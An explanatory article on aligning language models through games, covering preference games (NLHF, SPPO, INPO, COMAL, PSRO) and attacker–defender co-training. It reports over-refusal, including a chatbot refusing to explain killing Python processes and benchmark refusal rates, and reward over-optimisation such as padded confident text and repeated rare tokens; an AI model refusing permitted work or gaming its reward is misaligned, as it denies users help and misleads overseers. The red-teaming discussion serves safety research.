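# Aligning language models by training them in games against populations of opponents

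## How language models are aligned, and the case for training them in games

Game-theoretic alignment is a family of methods that train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by making them compete. "Alignment" means getting a model to behave as people intend, which includes being useful as well as safe. In one version, two models answer the same question and a judge picks the better answer. In another, one model writes prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour and a second model has to respond safely. The opponent usually changes during training, and a model may face a whole population of opponents. Researchers hope that a model that does well against every rival in the game will also do well with real users and against real attackers.

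These games modify an existing training process, and most of their vocabulary comes from it.

### Learning from human feedback

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it produces an answer by drawing one token after another. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a model at this stage is given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, then John McCain, and then fragments of web metadata. After further training, a model gives the name, adds the dates in office and stops.

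That further training treats the model as a policy, which in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) is a rule that gives each situation a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the situation is a prompt $x$ and the action is a complete answer $y$, so the policy is $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of that answer given that prompt.

The classic method for aligning language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the raw model on example questions and answers until it follows instructions. They then show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a separate reward model to predict those choices. In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.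 By Lambert's account, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples in the first step, 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 in the third. Developers now combine RLHF with many other methods, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and code problems where a program can check the answer.

A reward model gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$, but the data consist of choices between pairs. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry formula:

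$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Developers tune the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula makes the strong assumption that gaps between scores add up. If answer A leads B by one point and B leads C by one point, then A must beat C 88% of the time. But if most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proposed a game between policies partly to avoid this restriction.

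There is also a problem with pushing the score too hard. It is a stand-in for what people want, and strong optimisation turns up answers that score well for bad reasons. Lambert mentions wordy, confident-sounding text that is no more helpful, and rare tokens repeated because they happen to raise the score. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually a frozen copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning:

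$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The last part is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term. It is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. If the reference policy gives a certain answer one time in a thousand and the trained policy gives it one time in ten, the log ratio for that answer is about 4.6, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty lowers its reward by about 0.46 points. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The penalty limits the damage from a faulty score but does not correct it, and Lambert considers some over-optimisation unavoidable whenever the reward is a learned model.

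A judge is the model or classifier whose verdicts supply the payoff in training. It can be a reward model, a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers, or a safety classifier that labels responses harmful or harmless. Human comparisons are expensive, so trained or prompted models do most of the judging in the experiments.

### Best responses and equilibria

A game, in the mathematical sense, has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Here the strategies are policies. *Large Language Models as Agents in Two-Player Games* (Liu, Sun and Li, 2024) sorts two-player games by how the payoffs relate. In a zero-sum game, the two payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Games whose payoffs add up to another constant work the same way. For example, if each payoff is a player's chance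 of winning, the two add up to one. In a purely cooperative game, both players receive the same payoff. General-sum games place no restriction on how the payoffs relate, and most mix conflict with shared interest.

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

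In a small zero-sum example, an attacker sends either a harmful request in disguise or a harmless request that looks harmful. The defender cannot tell which it has received and must either answer or refuse. The numbers are the defender's payoffs, and the attacker's are their negatives.

| | Defender answers | Defender refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in disguise | −1 | +1 |
| Harmless request that looks harmful | +1 | −1 |

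If the defender always refuses, the attacker's best response is to send only harmless requests, and the defender loses every round. If the defender always answers, the attacker switches to harmful requests. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses between its two options at random with equal probability, and the average payoff is zero.

A defender that refuses half the time averages a payoff of zero whatever the attacker sends, and no other strategy in this game has a better worst case. In any zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has the best worst case available. That worst case can still be poor, and here the defender answers half of the harmful requests it receives. A real model can do better only because it can read the request and often tell whether it is harmful.

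*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a system whose refusal reward has the same pattern of signs as the table. The system also has a separate reward for responses that do no harm. The dataset determines whether each starting request is harmful, and the attacker disguises the request. The dataset includes harmless requests because a defender that met only harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

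Researchers disagree about whether an attack game should be zero-sum. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue that reversing the defender's payoff makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a safe alternative to one. In their general-sum version, the attacker is rewarded when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so gibberish earns it nothing. However, an equilibrium of a general-sum game does not automatically guarantee the floor described above, so any claim of robustness needs a separate argument.

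### Two games under one name

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on two quite different games, and readers can easily apply a conclusion about one to the other by mistake.

In the preference game, two or more policies answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the chance that the judge prefers its answer. All players have the same role and options. Munos and colleagues interpret the judge's output as the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer one answer to the other, so the answers don't need scores. A policy at equilibrium is called a Nash policy. Leaving the KL term aside, no rival beats it more than half the time. The reason to train against an opponent that changes is that a policy that has learned to beat one fixed source of rival answers has no guarantee against a stronger rival, as Cai and colleagues note.

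In the attack game, the attacker writes the prompt or plants text in something the model will read, such as a web page, and the defender has to respond safely and usefully. This approach is usually compared with defender-only training, in which developers train the model on a fixed set of attack prompts. Liu and colleagues argue that defender-only training keeps the defender permanently behind, because attackers specialise in the weaknesses of a model that has already changed. Co-training updates both sides together so that each adapts to the other. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a defender at equilibrium responds to any prompt in a way the judge considers safe.

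So "robust" means something different in each game. In the preference game, the prompts come from a fixed source and the rival never alters them, so winning is no evidence that a model can handle hostile prompts. A defender that does well in the attack game may still write worse answers to ordinary questions. Liu and colleagues found that training on the game's reward alone could lower the quality of open-ended conversation, so they added ordinary fine-tuning on example answers to protect it.

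### Why safety takes two numbers

The standard measure for an attack game is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that lead to a harmful response or action. A lower rate is safer, but a model can reach zero by refusing every request, which would make it useless.

The missing half is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Lambert gives an example from 2023, when the chatbot Claude 2.1 declined to explain how to "kill" Python processes on a server, an everyday task for a programmer. *OR-Bench* (2024), the first large benchmark for this failure, contains 80,000 prompts that models should not refuse and 600 toxic ones to catch models that answer everything.

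Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both failures in 21 openly available models. Their harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe response. Four of the models, tested on OR-Bench, show how far apart the numbers can be:

| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
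| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.7% | 40.7% |

Of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-7B has the lowest over-refusal rate but is by far the worst on harmful requests. Airavata-7B refuses two in five harmless prompts and still complies with more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the two rates were essentially uncorrelated (−0.03).

The correlation compares finished models from different makers, whose training differed in many ways at once, so it does not mean that a developer can make a given model more cautious without causing more needless refusals. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) looks at defences that developers add to a model, and the highly conservative ones often improved safety but also caused needless refusals. For co-training, the useful question is therefore whether it lowers attack success without increasing needless refusals in the same model.

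Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. Two rates are comparable only if they are valid measurements of the same quantity. A rate depends on the set of attacks, the judge that decides what counts as success, and the number of tries. An attack with a 1% chance of working has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred independent tries, so a model's single-try and best-of-a-hundred rates can differ greatly. Al Hasan and Biswas ran two judges from different model families and found that over-refusal figures barely changed between them, while harmful compliance figures varied substantially.

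The line between refusing and complying is also unclear. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* counts partial refusals of harmless prompts as over-refusal, and *OR-Bench* calls refusal "a false binary", since a model can respond helpfully without supplying the harmful part. Paulus and colleagues train their defender to respond this way, rewarding it for answering harmful requests with safe information on a related subject.

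### The argument in four premises

The case for training language models in games is that it should improve their behaviour outside the games as well as their play. Connecting the two requires four premises.

1. The judge's verdict stands for what people want. Everything the players learn about good and bad answers reaches them through the payoff, and the judge sets the payoff.

2. A policy at equilibrium is robust to every opponent in the game. This is a mathematical claim, so what matters is which opponents the game includes and what payoff the proof uses.

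3. Training gets close to equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove convergence for a policy that works like a lookup table, with a separate entry for each prompt and answer. Real models share their parameters across all prompts and learn from samples. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

4. The opponents trained against stand for those met in use. In the system that Paulus and colleagues built, for instance, the KL penalty keeps the attacker close to ordinary readable text, so the defender practises against attacks in natural language and leaves other kinds to separate filters.

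Any of these premises can fail while the others hold. For example, a policy could be exactly at equilibrium under a judge that favours long, flattering answers. Or the judge could be sound and the training close to ideal, but the attackers used in training could be much weaker than those the model faces after release. The following sections test each premise against the proofs and experiments.

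## The preference game, in which no rival's answers win more than half the time

In the preference game, the second premise (that a policy at equilibrium is robust to every opponent in the game) can be proved in a few lines. The payoff comes from a preference model, which takes a prompt $x$ and two answers and estimates $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$, the chance that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model prompted to pick the better of two answers and then training it on human comparisons. The two answers' chances of beating each other must add up to 1, so if $y$ has a 70% chance of beating $y'$, then $y'$ has a 30% chance of beating $y$. Any policy therefore has exactly a 50% chance of beating a copy of itself.

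### The objective and its guarantee

Let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the chance that an answer drawn from policy $\pi$ beats one drawn from $\pi'$, averaged over prompts. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), the method that Munos and colleagues proposed, looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi') \;-\; \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;+\; \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

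One player chooses $\pi$ to win, the other chooses $\pi'$ to make $\pi$ lose, and each player's objective includes the KL penalty. For any positive $\beta$ the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy.

To see where the 50% comes from, drop the penalty. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium, and because the players have identical options, there is one in which both use the same policy $\pi^*$. At equilibrium no rival $\pi$ can do better against $\pi^*$ than $\pi^*$ does against itself, so

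$$P(\pi \succ \pi^*) \;\le\; P(\pi^* \succ \pi^*) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

No rival wins more than half the time. The proof requires no assumptions about how people form preferences, so it also holds for preferences that no set of scores can reproduce.

With the penalty restored, the same steps give a weaker result:

$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} - \beta\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

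A rival that stays as close to the reference policy as $\pi^*$ does cannot win more than half the time, but a rival that strays further might. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the rival's KL divergence from the reference policy is one unit larger than that of $\pi^*$, the guaranteed win rate of $\pi^*$ drops to 40%.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, measure distance from equilibrium by the duality gap. If $J(\pi, \pi')$ is the penalised payoff above and $\pi'$ stands for any rival, then

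$$\text{gap of } \pi \;=\; \max_{\pi'}\, J(\pi', \pi) \;-\; \min_{\pi'}\, J(\pi, \pi')$$

The first term is the best that any rival can do against $\pi$, and the second is the worst that $\pi$ can do against any rival. Without the penalty, the gap is twice the amount by which the strongest rival's win rate exceeds 50%, so a policy whose strongest rival beats it 60% of the time has a gap of 0.2. The gap is hard to compute for a real language model because finding the strongest rival is itself a training problem.

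### Three answers in a cycle

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. People prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total wins over the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 30% | 1.2 |
| B | 10% | 50% | 60% | 0.7 |
| C | 70% | 40% | 50% | 1.1 |

A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to equal numbers of the three comparisons has to match each answer's total wins, so it ranks A first, C second and B last. This gets two of the three pairs backwards. The fitted scores imply that A beats C 53% of the time and C beats B 63% of the time, but the true rates are 30% and 40%. A policy that maximises this reward always answers A. A rival that always answers C then beats it 70% of the time, which makes the duality gap 0.4.

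Each single answer loses to one of the others, and so does any mixture of only two. The equilibrium must therefore use all three, in shares $a$, $b$ and $c$. It must also break exactly even against each answer. None of its three margins can be negative, and their weighted average is its margin against itself, which is zero. Measuring margins from 50%, this gives:

- against A: $0.2c - 0.4b = 0$
- against B: $0.4a - 0.1c = 0$
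- against C: $0.1b - 0.2a = 0$

So $b = 2a$ and $c = 4a$, and the shares are 1/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 4/7 for C. The win rates confirm it:

- against A: $\tfrac{1}{7}(0.5) + \tfrac{2}{7}(0.1) + \tfrac{4}{7}(0.7) = 0.5$
- against B: $\tfrac{1}{7}(0.9) + \tfrac{2}{7}(0.5) + \tfrac{4}{7}(0.4) = 0.5$
- against C: $\tfrac{1}{7}(0.3) + \tfrac{2}{7}(0.6) + \tfrac{4}{7}(0.5) = 0.5$

B has the fewest total wins but appears in the mixture twice as often as A, because each answer's share depends on the margin between the other two. A is rare because B's lead over C is small. No rival wins more than half the time against the mixture, but an answer's share does not measure how many people like it.

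Mixing makes the result more stable. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people, each about a third of the population, whose combined preferences form a cycle. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, a fitted reward ranks one answer highest, and if it is slightly larger, the reward ranks another highest, so a reward-maximising policy would switch completely from one to the other. The equilibrium policy gives each answer about a third of the time in both cases.

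### Learning the equilibrium by self-play

Training a best response to the current policy, then a best response to that one, and so on, never reaches the equilibrium in the example. The best response to A is C, the best response to C is B, and the best response to B is A, so training keeps cycling through the three.

Self-play methods take smaller steps. The policy plays against a copy of itself, and answers that beat the copy become somewhat more likely. The classic rule is multiplicative weights:

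$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}}{Z_t}$$

Here $P(y \succ \pi_t)$ is the answer's win rate against the current policy, $\eta$ is the step size, and $Z_t$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If A, B and C start with equal shares, A wins 56.7% of the time against the mixture, C 53.3% and B 40%. One step with $\eta = 1$ changes the shares to 35.5% for A, 34.4% for C and 30.1% for B.

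For a language model, $Z_t$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) avoids the sum with a method called SPPO, which takes logarithms of the rule and replaces $\log Z_t$ with the constant $\eta/2$. This is a good approximation for small steps because the policy's average win rate against itself is exactly one half. In the step above, $\log Z_t$ is 0.5025 and $\eta/2$ is 0.5.

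The update then becomes a regression problem. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, sets out the loop. The current model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge estimates how often each beats the others, and training adjusts the new model to minimise

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\Big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\Big)\right)^2$$

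where $\hat P$ is the estimated win rate. An answer that wins more than half its comparisons becomes more probable, and one that wins fewer becomes less probable.

Zhang and colleagues remove the normalising factor exactly. Their method, INPO, compares two answers to the same prompt, and $Z_t$ cancels when one logarithm is subtracted from the other. For a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$, define

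$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - (1-\eta\beta)\log\frac{\pi_t(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_l)} - \eta\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}$$

INPO trains the model to bring $h$ close to $\eta/2$ for every pair. A single verdict is a noisy estimate of an answer's overall win rate, but both answers come from the current policy, so the noise averages out and the best fit is the intended update. INPO needs only one verdict per pair, whereas SPPO needs an estimated win rate for each answer. Wu and colleagues criticize pairwise losses because they can widen the gap between winner and loser without making the winner more likely.

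SPO, which Swamy and colleagues developed independently of SPPO, uses the same exponential rule in a more general setting. According to Wu and colleagues, Swamy's group implemented the update with standard reinforcement learning algorithms and tested it on robotics and game tasks.

### The average policy and the last policy

The first step in the example raised A's share from 33% to 35.5%, although its equilibrium share is only 14%. This is typical of multiplicative weights. While B is common, A does well and its share grows. That favours C, whose growth then favours B, so the policy keeps circling the equilibrium. The average of the policies across all steps does converge to the equilibrium, and most of the early proofs are about that average.

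However, developers deploy the last policy. To use the average, they would have to keep every past version of the model and choose one at random for each answer. In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) ran several methods on a three-answer cycle much like the one above. SPPO and two other iterative methods spiralled away from the equilibrium.

The KL penalty in INPO pulls each update back towards the reference policy, which damps the circling. Zhang and colleagues prove that the last policy converges, but to the equilibrium of the penalised game. In the worked example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives each answer equally often, the equilibrium moves to about 28% A, 20% B and 52% C, and a rival that always answers C beats it 54% of the time. INPO showed a constant gap of this kind in the *COMAL* test.

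COMAL, the method that gives the paper its name, removes the gap by moving the reference policy. It solves the penalised game, uses the solution as the new reference, and repeats. Each round brings the policy closer to the true equilibrium or leaves it unchanged, and once the policy reaches the equilibrium, the penalty no longer pulls it away. COMAL was the only method tested that reached the equilibrium. Its convergence theorem assumes an equilibrium that gives some probability to every answer the starting model could produce, so the theorem as stated does not cover prompts with a single winning answer.

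| Method | Game solved | What converges in theory |
|---|---|---|
| SPO, SPPO | No KL term | Average of past policies |
| Nash-MD, INPO | Fixed KL term | Last policy |
| COMAL | No KL term | Last policy |

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains a policy by playing it against a blend of itself and the reference policy. On text summarisation, a version with a small share of the reference policy in the blend beat an RLHF model in 60% of comparisons judged by Google's PaLM 2. Pure self-play won 49% of its comparisons with the RLHF model, and a model trained only to beat the starting model won 15%. Munos and colleagues do not claim this proves their approach is better, because the RLHF model learned from a reward model and the others from a preference model.

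A weak penalty has drawbacks too. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the distance to equilibrium grows with $1/\beta^2$. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the harder case in which the learner has only the verdicts it has collected. They show that the losses of standard iterative methods can grow exponentially in $1/\beta$, because a policy that samples only from itself may rarely try the answers it needs to learn about. They address this by adding deliberate exploration. Removing the penalty is also risky when the judge is imperfect. According to *RSPO* (2025), SPPO can drift towards answers that the preference model judges poorly.

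To test this theory on real models, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B for up to 18 rounds. According to the judge used in training, COMAL beat every competing method at least 60% of the time on Llama and at least 56% of the time on Qwen. It beat the Llama starting model 90% of the time, compared with 94% for iterative IPO, which makes sense for a method that guards against the strongest rival rather than maximizing its win rate against a weak one.

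When GPT-4 judged each model against a fixed baseline, most of the lead disappeared. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the Llama model trained with COMAL scored 53.5%, against 51.6% for INPO. On Arena-Hard it scored 41.3%, behind iterative IPO at 43.8%. Two models can score similarly against a fixed baseline and still be unequal head to head, so these results do not refute the 60% figure. But they are only weak evidence that reaching the equilibrium does much to improve how a judge outside the game rates a model's answers.

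### When the game changes the answer

If preferences fit a single reward through the Bradley–Terry formula, the equilibrium of the game without a KL term is the same policy that reward maximisation produces, which gives the highest-reward answer every time. That answer beats every other answer more than half the time, so any policy that sometimes gives a different answer loses to one that always gives the highest-reward one.

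The two objectives can still lead to different policies if a model cannot produce the best answer reliably. Suppose one policy always writes an answer that scores 1, while another writes an answer that scores 11 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average reward, 1.1, but wins only about 34% of comparisons with the first.

The equilibrium and a fitted Bradley–Terry reward can also favor different answers when preferences contain no cycle. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 51% of the time, while Y beats Z 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry reward ranks Y first because its win rates add up to 1.44, against 1.02 for X. The equilibrium policy always answers X. It is not obvious that people are better off with X, which narrowly wins both its comparisons, than with Y, which narrowly loses one and overwhelmingly wins the other.

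Most papers on these methods base their case on cycles in human preferences, so it matters how often these occur. A group's preferences can cycle even if each person's are consistent. If a third of people rank three answers ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Whether individuals have cyclic preferences has long been disputed. Wu and colleagues cite 1969 experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky, while Munos and colleagues treat the question as unsettled.

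Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give the most detailed theoretical estimates of how often Condorcet cycles occur. They prove that some reward can rank answers the way majorities do if and only if there is no such cycle. When they divided an imaginary population at random among the six possible rankings of three answers, about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. For larger sets of answers, they assume each labeller draws a ranking at random, with some answers tending to rank higher than others. Under this assumption, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

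That theorem is weaker evidence about people's preferences than it seems. It assumes that a random person prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \lambda_j)$, where the $\lambda$s are fixed weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula in another notation, so for any fixed set of answers with unequal weights, a large enough panel would show no cycle. The cycles come from asking a small panel about a great many answers, some nearly tied.

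Whether a cycle affects the equilibrium also depends on where it is among the answers. Liu, Long and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats all of them. The equilibrium is to always give the fourth answer. They prove more generally that, leaving out exact ties, the equilibrium is a single answer if and only if one answer beats every other by majority.

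There is little direct evidence of cyclic preferences in language model data. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests preference models on cyclic data, but its experimenters created the cycles by switching criteria, for example judging one pair of answers on honesty and the next on helpfulness. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Its "voters" were metrics such as accuracy, running time and length, and a subject counted if a search over all sets of three metrics found at least one cycle. Both results make it plausible that people who weigh several criteria could produce cycles, but neither study counted cycles in people's choices.

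Zhang and colleagues offer indirect evidence of cycles. They put the accuracy of Bradley–Terry reward models at about 70% and report that preference models do clearly better. But a preference model also has the advantage of reading both answers side by side, so its better accuracy need not mean that it has picked up cycles.

In most experiments the judge is a model, and models' choices do form cycles. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), these cycles may come from mixing several orderings, each of them consistent. If so, the equilibrium is a compromise among the judge's conflicting orderings, which may have little to do with disagreements among people.

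### What a 50% guarantee is worth

The guarantee only compares a policy with its rivals, so a policy can meet it even if all of their answers are bad. In COMAL's version of the game, the rivals are also limited to answers that the starting model could have produced. A narrow majority is enough to win, so if 51% of people prefer one answer and the other 49% find it offensive, the Nash policy gives that answer every time.

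Within those limits, the equilibrium has some attractive properties, and *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines which payoffs preserve them. If one answer beats every other by majority, the equilibrium selects it even when the preference model badly misjudges the margins, provided that the model puts every comparison on the correct side of 50%. For example, reporting 95% when the true figure is 55% does not change which answer is selected.

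If no answer beats all the others, a sensible policy should at least stay inside the Smith set, the smallest group of answers whose members each beat every answer outside it. In the worked example, the Smith set is A, B and C, and a fourth answer that lost narrowly to all three would never appear at equilibrium. Shi and colleagues prove that, for payoffs without a sudden jump at 50%, staying inside the Smith set also requires the two directions of a comparison to add up to 100%. They note that several preference models used in practice do not guarantee this.

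The equilibrium is much worse at reproducing the spread of human preferences. If 51% of people prefer the first of two answers, a policy that matches their preferences gives that answer 51% of the time. Shi and colleagues proved that, under fairly natural conditions, no payoff has such a policy as its only equilibrium. The conditions are that the payoff for a pair of answers can depend smoothly on the ratio of their target probabilities, but not on the number of possible answers. Letting the payoff depend on that number makes matching possible, but for a language model the number is enormous and unknown. The limit is specific to the game, because a modified version of RLHF can match preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

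Matching is undesirable on factual questions, because a model would give a wrong answer 20% of the time if 20% of people believed it. It matters more on questions of opinion or taste, where Liu, Long and colleagues are more hopeful. They prove that a single majority winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows, so the equilibrium usually mixes several answers. But this result uses the same ranking model as their theorem on cycles. A large population with unequal weights would have a majority winner, so the equilibrium would be a single answer.

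### Offering several answers

A model can serve a divided population better by offering each user several answers to choose from. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) considers a model that draws $k$ answers and lets the user pick a favourite. The best such a model can guarantee is that the favourite beats a rival's single answer $k/(k+1)$ of the time, which is one half for one answer, two thirds for two and 90% for nine.

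Drawing repeatedly from the ordinary Nash policy does not achieve this. Suppose 51% of users strongly prefer X and 49% strongly prefer Y. The Nash policy always gives X, so ten draws produce ten copies of X, and 49% of users still prefer a rival that offers Y.

Cai and Zheng's solution is a game with $k+1$ players, each of whom gives one answer and wins if the user prefers it to all the others. When everyone uses the same policy, each player wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time, by symmetry. At equilibrium no player can do better by switching policies, so a rival's answer beats $k$ draws from the equilibrium policy at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time. The $k$ draws therefore win at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time. The payoff matters because if each player instead earned its average win rate against the others, the ordinary Nash policy would already be an equilibrium.

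For $k = 2$ and the divided population above, if identical answers share a win equally, the equilibrium policy gives X 53% of the time and Y 47%. Two draws from this policy include the user's favourite about 75% of the time, compared with 51% for two draws from the Nash policy.

The variety is a disadvantage when the user sees fewer answers than planned. Cai and Zheng's guaranteed win rate for a policy built for nine answers falls to 10% if the user sees only one, whereas the Nash policy guarantees 50%. Training is also harder. For $k = 1$, there are algorithms whose last policy provably converges, but there is no general proof that self-play reaches an equilibrium with three or more players.

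## Why one opponent is not enough

A model trained only against its latest opponent can win every round without getting closer to equilibrium. In the three-answer example, it moves from A to C to B and back to A. Each new policy beats the one before it, so a chart of win rates against the latest opponent would show steady success. After 300 rounds, the newest policy would still lose to some single answer at least 60% of the time.

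One remedy is the small steps of self-play. The other is to keep old opponents and train against many of them at once.

### Answering the average of past opponents

The oldest method of this kind is fictitious play. In each round, the player finds the best response to the mixture of all opponents so far, weighting every round equally, and adds that response to the mixture. Brown proposed the method, and Robinson proved that it converges in two-player zero-sum games, as *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) recounts.

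If the record starts with a single A, the best response is C. Against a record of one A and one C, the best response is still C, which wins 60% of the time. If ties go to the current answer, C remains the best response for seven rounds. Then B is best for five rounds, A for five, and C for the next 25. The runs get longer because each new answer changes a longer record less.

| Rounds | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Strongest rival's win rate |
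|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 70% (C) |
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 53% (B) |
| 100 | 16% | 19% | 65% | 51.3% (C) |
| 1,000 | 16.3% | 28.4% | 55.3% | 50.4% (C) |
| Equilibrium | 14.3% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 50% |

As with multiplicative weights, only the average over all rounds converges. The newest response is always a single answer, and it is as easy to beat in round 1,000 as in round 1.

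From 100 rounds to 1,000, the strongest rival's lead over 50% shrinks about threefold. That fits a rate of $t^{-1/2}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds, which Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 for all zero-sum games. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) lists a generalised rock-paper-scissors among the games for which researchers have verified this rate, but the conjecture is false in general. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives a game with ten options per player in which the duality gap shrinks no faster than $t^{-1/3}$. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs, for every whole number $k \ge 2$, a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ options in which the gap shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$. With $k = 10$, the game has 116 options, and halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many rounds. These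 games are artificial, and nobody knows whether human preferences over answers resemble them. But a language model has far more than 116 possible answers, so we can conclude little about a training run of realistic length from a proof that the average eventually converges.

### Building a population

The double oracle algorithm chooses better weights for past opponents. It keeps a small set of strategies, solves the game restricted to that set, adds a best response to the resulting equilibrium, and repeats. In the example it starts with A and adds C. Since C beats A, the equilibrium of the two-answer game is to play C every time, so the algorithm next adds B. With all three answers in the set, the equilibrium is the 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 mixture. Nothing beats this mixture, so the algorithm stops, having found the exact equilibrium after adding two answers.

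It also had to list every answer in the game to get there. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) points out the same worst case in rock-paper-scissors. In larger games, the hope is that an equilibrium needs only a small fraction of the strategies.

Lanctot and colleagues turned double oracle into a training method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO), in which each member of the population is a whole policy, usually a neural network:

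1. Play the policies in the population against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Solve the small game defined by the table, which gives a mixture over the population.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new policy, fill in its row and column of the table, and repeat until the new policy can't beat the mixture.

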